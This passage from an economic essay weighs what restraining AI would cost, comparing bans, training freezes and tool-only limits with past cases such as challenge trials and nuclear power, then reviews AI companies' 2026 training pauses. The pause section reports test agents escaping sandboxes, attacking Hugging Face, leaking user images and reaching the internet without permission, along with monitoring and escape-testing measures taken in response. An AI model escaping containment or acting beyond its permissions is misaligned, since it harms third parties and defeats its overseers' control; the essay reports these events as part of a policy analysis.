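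For geoengineering, the spread of benefits explains the restraint of cities and companies better than that of the United States, China or India. AI Impacts puts a large country's gain at $10 billion, which would be only 1% of a $1 trillion gain to the world and would explain the country's inaction well. But the $10 billion looks too low, because AI Impacts bases it on what governments already spend on climate policy and expect to gain from it. A country that suffers a tenth of $1 trillion in climate damage could gain up to $100 billion by preventing it, and would spend at most $10 billion. Wagner's argument relies on this kind of calculation.

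Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna could have earned much from finishing their vaccines two months sooner, because demand was not changing that quickly. President Trump had more at stake. He badly wanted a vaccine before the election of November 3, 2020, and Pfizer announced its results six days after it. He could have captured a good deal of the value of an earlier vaccine, but the United States still ran no challenge trial. Review boards and the drug regulator made the relevant decisions, and they would not have shared in an election victory.

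Korzekwa also describes an asymmetry in how people judge regulators. They blame regulators who approve something that goes wrong, give them little credit when it goes well, and rarely hold them responsible for the harm done by refusing. Let B be the benefit of approval and L the expected harm, and suppose the regulator feels a share c of the benefit as credit and a share b of the harm as blame. The regulator approves only if

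c · B > b · L

If c is zero, no benefit is large enough. A review board that would be blamed for one volunteer's death but get no credit for saving 150,000 lives has reason to refuse a trial even when the chance of a death is below 1%. A government that sprayed the stratosphere would face a similar risk of blame, because its neighbors could hold it responsible for every later drought and flood.

The asymmetry is only partial, since health agencies exist to create public benefits and governments have paid heavily to develop solar panels. Korzekwa puts more weight on social norms. He expects that a company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived, however much it stood to earn.

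If restraint depended on substitutes, we would have expected it to collapse for both geoengineering and human challenge trials, because the public was giving up so much. Considering who captures the value leads to a revised claim, that restraint lasts when the people who decide on it lose little by it. Cheap substitutes are one way this can happen, because they reduce the loss for everyone, including the decision-makers. The revised claim also fits the German utilities that owned coal plants and the Louisiana oil workers who did not want imported oil.

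Drago's objection also applies to the revised claim, because it is easy to say afterward that nobody stood to gain from ending a restraint. But it was clear before the 2020 election that Trump stood to gain from an early vaccine, and the case suggests that who has the power to refuse matters as well as who would profit.

Stardust will provide another test, because it is trying to use patents to turn a public benefit into a private one. In a 2023 presentation to investors, which it now calls outdated, the company forecast revenue of about $1.5 billion a year from 2035. That would be 0.15% of a $1 trillion benefit, a much smaller share than the 7% that American railroads captured, but enough to motivate a company. Seeking a profit may also provoke resistance. The patent application helped end the British balloon experiment in 2012, and critics now object to Stardust partly because it wants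 to make a profit. Korzekwa expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of geoengineering or nuclear power, and AI companies already earn a great deal from it.

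## What AI is worth and what could replace it

A government that wanted to restrain AI after a disaster could ban all use of AI. It could ban only autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and testing a program. Or it could allow existing systems but stop companies from training more capable ones. These measures would cost very different amounts because people would use a different substitute in each case.

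| What people give up | Best substitute | Cost at the start | How the cost changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of any AI | Human labor and ordinary software | Large | Grows as AI improves and firms reorganize around it |
| Use of autonomous agents | AI tools that assist people | Moderate, probably highest in programming | Grows as agents become more reliable |
| Training of more capable models | Today's best models | Close to zero for users | Could grow very fast |

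### What companies earn and what users gain

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported revenue of $33.24 billion for the nine months to September 2026 in its filing to sell shares to the public, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That was about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). By August, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was bringing in more than $40 billion a year, roughly double the rate at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its latest quarterly level for a year, the two companies would together take in a little over $100 billion annually, or around 0.1% of world output.

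Revenue is a poor measure of what society would lose from a ban, because AI companies spend so much to earn it. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $17.5 billion on operations in that quarter to earn $17 billion in revenue. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). If people stopped using AI, much of the electricity and many of the engineers that this spending pays for could go to other work. Society would mainly lose the benefit that customers get beyond what they pay.

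Many people share that benefit. OpenAI says in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users. CTV News, in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, reports the company's claim that its models reach more than 2 million businesses. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimate what such tools are worth to Americans. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each user saw one offer, chosen at random between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted at each price, they calculated that the average user would need $124.50 to go a month without AI. For 115 million users over twelve months, this comes to $172 billion a year, a little over 0.5% of American GDP. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure at $183 billion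 for July 2026, with all of the increase due to new users.

As a share of GDP, that is close to Fogel's 0.6% for moving farm goods by rail. But half of the users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, those who refused account for $60 of the $124.50 average, nearly half of the measured benefit. Some may depend on AI for their work, and others may just have rejected the question, since nobody had to give anything up. A ban on chatbots would thus be a minor annoyance to most users and a serious loss to a minority, who would have much more reason to organize against it.

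Businesses gain too, though estimates of how much vary widely. Randomized trials and natural experiments now cover customer support, programming, legal analysis and other work (Rinehart, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, 2026). *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant helped about 5,000 customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among beginners. But in an early 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. Both results are old by the standards of the field, and the programming result in particular is weak evidence about agents that can now often finish a day's programming alone.

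Official statistics show smaller gains from AI than trials do. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of Danish workers to government records in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect a delay because firms usually have to reorganize before a new technology raises measured productivity. Alternatively, the gains in trials may be real, but workers spend the saved time on other things.

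International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* attributes two assumptions to the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a group of economic forecasters: AI could affect about 10% of American GDP in the short run, and it could save about 25% of labor costs where firms use it. If labor makes up three-fifths of the cost of that output, AI would save 1.5% of GDP, or somewhat under $500 billion a year. This rough estimate for the whole economy assumes that every affected firm has adopted AI, which isn't true yet. It also overlaps with the survey estimate, since nearly half of the survey's users used AI for work.

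A complete American ban on AI would therefore probably cost between 0.5 and 2% of GDP a year now. Going without its reactors cost Japan about 0.65%, and Germany less than half of that. A frightened country has therefore already borne a loss near the lower end of the range for a few years. But the value of AI is growing quickly, unlike that of the reactors' electricity, which was steady.

### The cost of stopping at today's models

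Under a freeze on training, users could keep every model they already had. The economic loss would be the value of the better models that companies would otherwise have built, so it would start near zero and grow over time.

Suppose AI is worth $300 billion a year to a country. Without restraint, that value grows by 50% a year. Under a freeze it still grows by 10%, because firms keep finding new uses for the models they have. These numbers are invented, but they show how the cost of a freeze catches up with the cost of a complete ban:

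| Years after restraint begins | Cost of a ban on all AI, billions of dollars a year | Cost of a freeze on training, billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 1 | 450 | 120 |
| 2 | 675 | 312 |
| 5 | 2,278 | 1,795 |

After five years, the freeze costs almost four-fifths as much as the ban. A society might adopt the freeze because it seems nearly free, then find it as hard to keep as a much harsher measure. In the duration formula from the first section, the freeze has a low starting cost and a very high g.

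Some of the gain from new models is lower cost rather than greater ability. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut what customers pay per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If the freeze capped only what models can do, companies could continue to make them cheaper, and the value of AI would grow faster than 10% a year during the freeze. But cheaper models can also be more dangerous, because people can run more of them for longer.

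Restraining AI would hurt shareholders long before it hurt users. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest public offering in history (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading, but *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion at the close. The share price had fallen only about 16% from its peak, so the two reports probably count shares differently.

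Both figures depend on models that don't exist yet. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analyst note for investors, calculated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion would require revenue of $345 to $450 billion in 2030. That is five to seven times Anthropic's current annual rate, and today's models are unlikely to bring in that much, especially as competitors cut their prices. A credible freeze on training could therefore take a large part off the share price in a day, even though everyone would still have access to existing models.

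But the share price does not measure what society would lose. It includes profits that Anthropic would take from rivals and savings on wages that workers would have received. It leaves out most of what users gain and all of the harm that AI might do to people who own no shares.

Investors have also lent money in the expectation of this future. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, of which $70 billion is due within a year, and it had $146.6 billion in cash and available credit at the end of September. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Money already spent on data centers is gone whether or not governments restrain AI, so it isn't part of the cost of restraint. But bondholders, pension funds and builders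 would lose money in a freeze and would probably fight it. A sudden freeze might also set off a financial crisis, which would count as a cost of restraint.

Because of competition, a company expects to lose more by freezing AI development alone than it would if all its competitors froze too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as an admission that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up AI development, and that it will not slow down alone. A freeze that bound every competitor would remove that fear, but the companies would still lose a lot by going without better models.

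### Going back a few months

After an attack, a government might withdraw only the most capable models (frontier models). Their users would switch to older models or to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Open-weight models are very good substitutes for the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on a set of benchmarks. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Developers can tune a model to score well on benchmarks, so the gap in daily work may be wider. Still, losing the newest model would set most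 users back by less than a year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found another hint that models can replace each other. People who used several AI tools didn't value AI noticeably more than people who used one, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave similar answers. The researchers asked about losing every tool at once, and most people would presumably accept far less money to give up just one.

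Because a frontier model has close substitutes, withdrawing it causes little economic loss, but the substitutes also limit how much the withdrawal can improve safety. If the model was dangerous because of its capabilities, open-weight models would match them within months unless their developers stopped too. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. By contrast, an older closed model is available only while its owner keeps running it, and Rijo reports that Anthropic warns investors about the problems customers face when it retires models their work depends on.

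### Tools in place of agents

The most developed proposal for giving up only part of AI comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks people can control systems that have only one or two of these properties. For example, a chess program is highly intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot can be capable and general while a person decides each step. A system with all three at or above the level of top human experts could replace people entirely, and he expects that nobody could reliably control one much more intelligent than its users.

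Aguirre wants governments to "close the gates" to systems that combine all three properties, and favors building what he calls Tool AI instead. Companies would have to report how much computation they use, and the law would limit how much they could use to train or run a model. He thinks regulators could enforce the limits through the hardware, since only a few firms make the specialized chips. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while developers of weaker or narrower systems would have some protection from lawsuits. Aguirre believes Tool AI could still transform medicine, science and education.

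If he is right, the substitute gives people most of what they want from AI, and restraint gives up only a modest amount of value. He even doubts that forgoing artificial general intelligence loses any value on balance, because he expects it to take power away from the people who build it. Companies, though, see a chance to automate a large part of the world's roughly $100 trillion of annual output. How long restraint lasts depends on how much value decision-makers believe they are giving up, and they have not accepted his view.

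Drago also wants AI that helps people finish a task instead of replacing them, but he relies more on the market than on limits. He expects workers to pay well for tools that keep them employable. He also points out that very few researchers can advance the most capable models, so their choice of what to build matters. Meta reportedly offered one of these researchers a billion dollars and was turned down. Drago worries about timing, because workers have money to spend on such tools only while they have jobs. If enough people lose their jobs, assistive AI could end up like American nuclear power, feasible but more expensive than the alternative.

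The founders of Mechanize think both hopes are mistaken. In the passages Drago quotes, Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will assist workers for a while because its abilities are still limited. But they argue that systems that need no human worker will be far more competitive in the long run, and that any country that refuses them will fall far behind.

The disagreement is partly about the cost of mistakes, which a simple calculation can show. Suppose a worker who costs $60 an hour needs half an hour for a task with an AI tool that costs $1, and 1% of the results contain an undetected mistake. An agent does the same task alone for $3. The table gives the average total cost of the task, including the damage from mistakes, with invented numbers throughout:

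| Damage from one mistake | Person with a tool | Agent that errs 5% of the time | Agent that errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $32 | $8 | $5 |
| $1,000 | $41 | $53 | $23 |
| $10,000 | $131 | $503 | $203 |

If the agent makes mistakes 5% of the time, it is cheaper than the assisted worker for any task where a mistake does less than $700 of damage. At 2%, the limit rises to $2,800. Once the agent makes mistakes as rarely as the assisted worker, it is cheaper for every task, which is in effect what Mechanize predicts. Drago can reasonably answer that this may take a long time in work where mistakes do a lot of damage, such as surgery.

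Aguirre's liability rule depends on the same calculation. A company that pays only a tenth of the damage will treat a $10,000 mistake as a $1,000 one, and may prefer an agent even when a person with a tool would be better for everyone. If the law makes someone pay the full amount, a person with a tool stays competitive for longer. Once agents become more reliable than people, though, the rule can't keep tools in use, and only a ban or a limit on computation would. The Mechanize reply is therefore strong against Drago's market but weaker against Aguirre's limits, if most of the important countries adopt them.

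Current spending on AI gives some support to each side. Rijo reports that business users of Claude who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, around 1% of what an American office worker costs an employer. For them AI is still mostly an aid. Programming agents are a much bigger business, and losing them would hurt more. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) describes Anthropic's goal of millions of autonomous collaborators working on assignments that last weeks. Anthropic also warned investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with them, which would make supervised agents a worse substitute over time.

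Tools and agents are also getting harder to tell apart. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging its chatbot with its agent for office work, so a customer can ask a simple question and hand over a long task in the same conversation. When Aguirre published his essay in March 2025, he could still describe autonomy as an ability that AI mostly lacked. Companies now sell much of what he wanted them not to build, though not yet at the level he fears most.

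### Military value

Armies already use AI for work that would be hard to do with people alone. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, a system that finds possible targets in images and other data. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army could use people instead of Maven, but it would need about a hundred times as many.

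In Ukraine's drone warfare, people cannot adequately replace AI at any price. A pilot steers an ordinary drone by radio, and jamming often breaks the link just before the drone reaches its target. Kateryna Bondar reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that software that steers the final approach without a pilot raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed per hit falls from almost seven to between one and two.

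Neither of these uses required a frontier model. Small, specialized programs can guide a drone, so a freeze on training larger general models would weaken armies much less today than a ban on all AI would. A freeze could hurt an army more in the future if more capable models turn out to be decisive in planning or cyberattacks. The harm would also depend on whether the army's opponents accept the same limit.

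The American military has also used frontier models. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude, through the contractor Palantir, in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any such restrictions. Later that month President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

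The case is still in the courts. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that the company lists its conflict with the administration among the risks to investors.

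The dispute is better evidence that the government considered Claude replaceable than that it considers AI indispensable. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of Trump's order, so the military could drop one supplier without giving up frontier models. One company's restraint has little effect on a military customer when competitors sell something similar. But the government's refusal to accept two restrictions does show that it highly values deciding for itself how to use AI. It was willing to lose a leading supplier and go to court over them, and it would presumably resist a treaty that imposed wider ones.

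### Why waiting makes restraint more expensive

Trump gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude, even though a replacement was available. The longer organizations build their work around a technology, the harder it is for them to stop using it.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to see why they should. By the time the harm is clear, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in gasoline. Car makers designed engines for leaded fuel and refiners built plants to make it, so removing the lead later meant altering both.

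The electrification of factories, as the economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), shows how such dependence builds up. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. They gained little and could have gone back to steam without much trouble. Later they gave each machine its own motor, tore out the shafts, and put up single-story buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work. Productivity rose sharply in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened. By then many factories could no longer use the old system as a substitute, because the buildings, equipment and skills it needed were gone.

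Most firms are probably still early in this process with AI, which would explain why its effects in official statistics are small. A company that gave its staff a chatbot last year can still take it away, but one that has stopped hiring junior programmers and lets agents maintain its software will find that harder, since it may have few people left who understand the code. PitchBook's analysts think that coding agents are already so embedded that customers keep them even when they change the underlying model. In their view, a benchmark lead disappears in 6 to 12 months, but switching costs remain. They were writing for investors, who welcome evidence that customers are locked in, but the mechanism is plausible.

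The measured value of AI today therefore understates what a later ban would cost, because AI improves while its substitute, human labor, gets worse as people lose the relevant skills or move to other jobs. The CFC case suggests the cost can also fall, because a binding rule led companies to develop replacements for the chemicals. Laws that favored supervised tools might do the same for AI. Without a rule, a company that wanted to be able to return to human labor would have to pay for staff and training it doesn't currently need, and a competitor that didn't do this would have lower costs.

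## The AI slowdowns of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed some of their AI training, mostly for a few weeks at a time. Customers kept the models they were already using, so the pauses resembled the early days of a freeze on training, when users lose almost nothing.

In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization would find it very hard to restrain at all, as Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) reported. The next month, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities in its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

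### OpenAI's first pauses

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and shut it down. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company later acknowledged dozens of other unauthorized actions by its agents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and some leaked private images from ChatGPT users. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own that summer, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

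On August 18, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Kahn dates this pause to late July.

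A second reason to slow down, unrelated to Hugging Face, emerged on August 7, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing at the "critical" level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

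OpenAI announced the two-week pause after it had ended. At that point the company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra. It set no date for the large run. It first wanted to train on a smaller scale, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

The slowdown on Astra ended sooner than the August announcement might have suggested. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later, 27 days after the first public warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the company's president calling it a "generational leap". OpenAI's policy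 required stronger safeguards for such a model but did not forbid its release.

OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. The company's revenue growth gives a rough upper limit on what the two-week pause cost. Revenue had about doubled in the eight months to August, to more than $40 billion a year. If the pause delayed all later growth by two weeks, revenue would remain about 4% lower than it would otherwise have been, or $1.6 billion a year lower at August's rate. The real loss was almost certainly much smaller, since the company kept selling its existing models and continued some of its research.

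The new monitoring may cost more than the pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. The company requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a certain capability use tools. The pause lasted two weeks, or 4% of a year, so adding 20% to the computing bill for much of the company's research would soon cost more. Similarly, after the Deepwater Horizon spill, the government lifted its halt on offshore drilling within months, but drillers went on paying for stricter well control.

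### Four endorsements and a second halt

By early September, OpenAI was considering a wider slowdown. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Several employees had resigned, and warnings from former researchers were spreading online.

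On September 12 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, and AI companies had adopted the word over the summer. Amodei argued that without pacing, disasters such as rogue agents taking over the internet were possible, perhaps within six months.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other leading companies endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of the three committed to a particular delay in the posts Berkowitz quotes, and Berkowitz wondered whether they would agree on what "slow" meant.

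Eight days after the essay, a model that OpenAI was testing reached the internet without permission. It was the first such incident the company had reported since announcing new safeguards in August, which were evidently incomplete. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models. Kahn reports that the company promised not to resume training until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had run further tests in which it attacked its own system.

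OpenAI resumed training on October 1, eleven days after the incident. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It gave models in training no internet access. By late October it had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

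That month, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

### A delay without an incident

The halts did not prevent a quick series of new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it by November 17. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a record 174 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, up from the previous record of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra. The record rose by those 5 points in the 67 days between the two models' releases, compared with the 2.6 points expected from the earlier trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

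Capabilities thus grew about twice as fast as the earlier trend during the months when companies were promising to slow down. Two releases are too few to measure speed well, though, because scores jump with each new model. The companies may also have done most of the training before September. Any effect of the pauses on training would appear in later models.

Anthropic's most important act of restraint was to delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Amodei revealed the delay at the end of November in his second essay on pacing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's trained parameters from theft and to improve its alignment,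 meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei would postpone the training again if necessary.

Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. This was a change from August, when Anthropic claimed that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

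The delay reduces the labor Anthropic devotes to making models more capable. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from that work to projects such as alignment. Customers lose nothing for now, because the current models remain available. But the company may lose ground to competitors, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

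Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. If it trained four such models a year, the waits would total 56 days, or 15% of the year. The slowdown would be smaller than that, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the waits.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the company only sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing, and that circumstances have at times forced its decisions.

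### Did the restraint fade?

Before Astra came out, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* warned that commercial pressure might end the slowdown early. The table compares how the main restraints ended or are supposed to end.

| What the company held back | Length | Reason for ending | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks, from late July | Stronger test environments and wider monitoring | Delay, then about 20% extra computing for monitored work |
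| OpenAI: Astra | 27 days from warning to release | Stronger safeguards | Stricter isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | To end after more evidence of alignment | Delay to its largest project of this kind |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | About 11 days, from September 20 | Fixes and new attack tests | Delay, and no internet access during training |
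| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks, to January | To end after better security and alignment | More than 100 employees moved, and part of its lead |

OpenAI says its two training halts ended because it had completed specific repairs, and the length of the halts makes this fairly believable. If fear decays at a rate of 0.1 a year and the cost of restraint grows at 0.5, the duration formula from the first section implies that a pause would fade after two weeks only when the perceived danger had started about 2% above the cost. That could happen once by chance, but it is unlikely to explain two halts of nearly the same length. A simpler explanation is that each repair took about two weeks.

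Cost can also shorten a pause by limiting what a company decides to fix. OpenAI both wrote the conditions for ending its halts and judged whether it had met them. The incident of September 20 showed that it had resumed work in August with a gap in its controls. Earlier in the year, the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reports that the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

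At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, by contrast, a regulator rather than TEPCO decided when the company had fixed its security failures. Outsiders could also see that the reactors were idle, whereas OpenAI announced its first training pause only after the pause had ended, and announced the October restart three weeks late.

The revised claim, which is about the losses of whoever decides, explains the pauses better than the claim about substitutes. Users lost almost nothing, so under the claim about substitutes the pauses should have lasted. But an AI company that pauses alone gives up part of its lead while its rivals keep going. The companies that decided to pause bore nearly all of the losses themselves, unlike the politicians behind the German phase-out.

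Even that conclusion rests on only a few months of evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own restraints and planned most of them to be short, and nobody had to maintain one for years while its cost rose. The incidents were mainly break-ins and leaks, so public fear presumably stayed far below what a deadly attack would cause. The events show that a company can interrupt valuable training for a couple of weeks, which few people would have doubted, but they don't show how quickly fear of AI decays or how long a government would hold companies to a ban they wanted to escape.

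### Other reasons to slow down

A shortage of computing power may have made restraint cheaper for OpenAI. Demand for Astra was so heavy in September that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui. When chips are scarce, a company that pauses training can use some of its training chips to serve paying customers. This could have made the halt after September 20 easier to accept, but it cannot explain the pause in late July, more than a month before Astra's release. The new monitoring also uses computing power that OpenAI could have sold.

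Plans to sell shares are a less convincing motive. Altman said on September 12 that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If OpenAI was waiting only to look responsible, that was an expensive way to do it. It might have had other reasons to wait, such as its heavy losses.

Amodei disclosed the pretraining delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The timing was convenient, because news of a delay could have worried buyers, but it is weak evidence of why Anthropic slowed down. Shareholders who had just bought in expecting profits from future models had reason to dislike the decision. According to Axios' August report on the Astra delay, some of the company's investors had already wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, though another found them credible.

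The wish to influence regulation is easier to believe. Fifty-one days before the congressional elections, Berkowitz described the September endorsements as perhaps the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Members of the House were urging Speaker Mike Johnson to keep them in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman thought focusing on safety was worth the sacrifices to maintain public confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

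David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic's delay partly meets his challenge, since no law required it. Amodei also wants states to remain free to adopt stricter rules than Congress does, which he would be unlikely to request if he hoped for weak regulation. Still, a rich company could afford audits and outside evaluators more easily than a small competitor could, so even a sincere proposal could benefit Anthropic.

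### The lead over China

Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also objected that slowing down would let China catch up. Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, because if they slowed more, Chinese projects would overtake them. An AI company in this position is like a country considering whether to give up a weapon that its opponent keeps building.

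The size of the American lead therefore matters. In his second essay, Amodei puts it at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks would use up about 23% of a six-month lead and 12% of a twelve-month one. But Raschka's comparison of open-weight and closed models suggests a lead of only about three months, and six weeks is almost half of that. Amodei may also be counting models that American companies have not released.

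If American companies lost six weeks every year but otherwise advanced as fast as their Chinese competitors, a twelve-month lead would last almost nine years and a three-month lead a little over two. This assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down too. They might, if they also feared losing control of their models or if export controls left them short of chips. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

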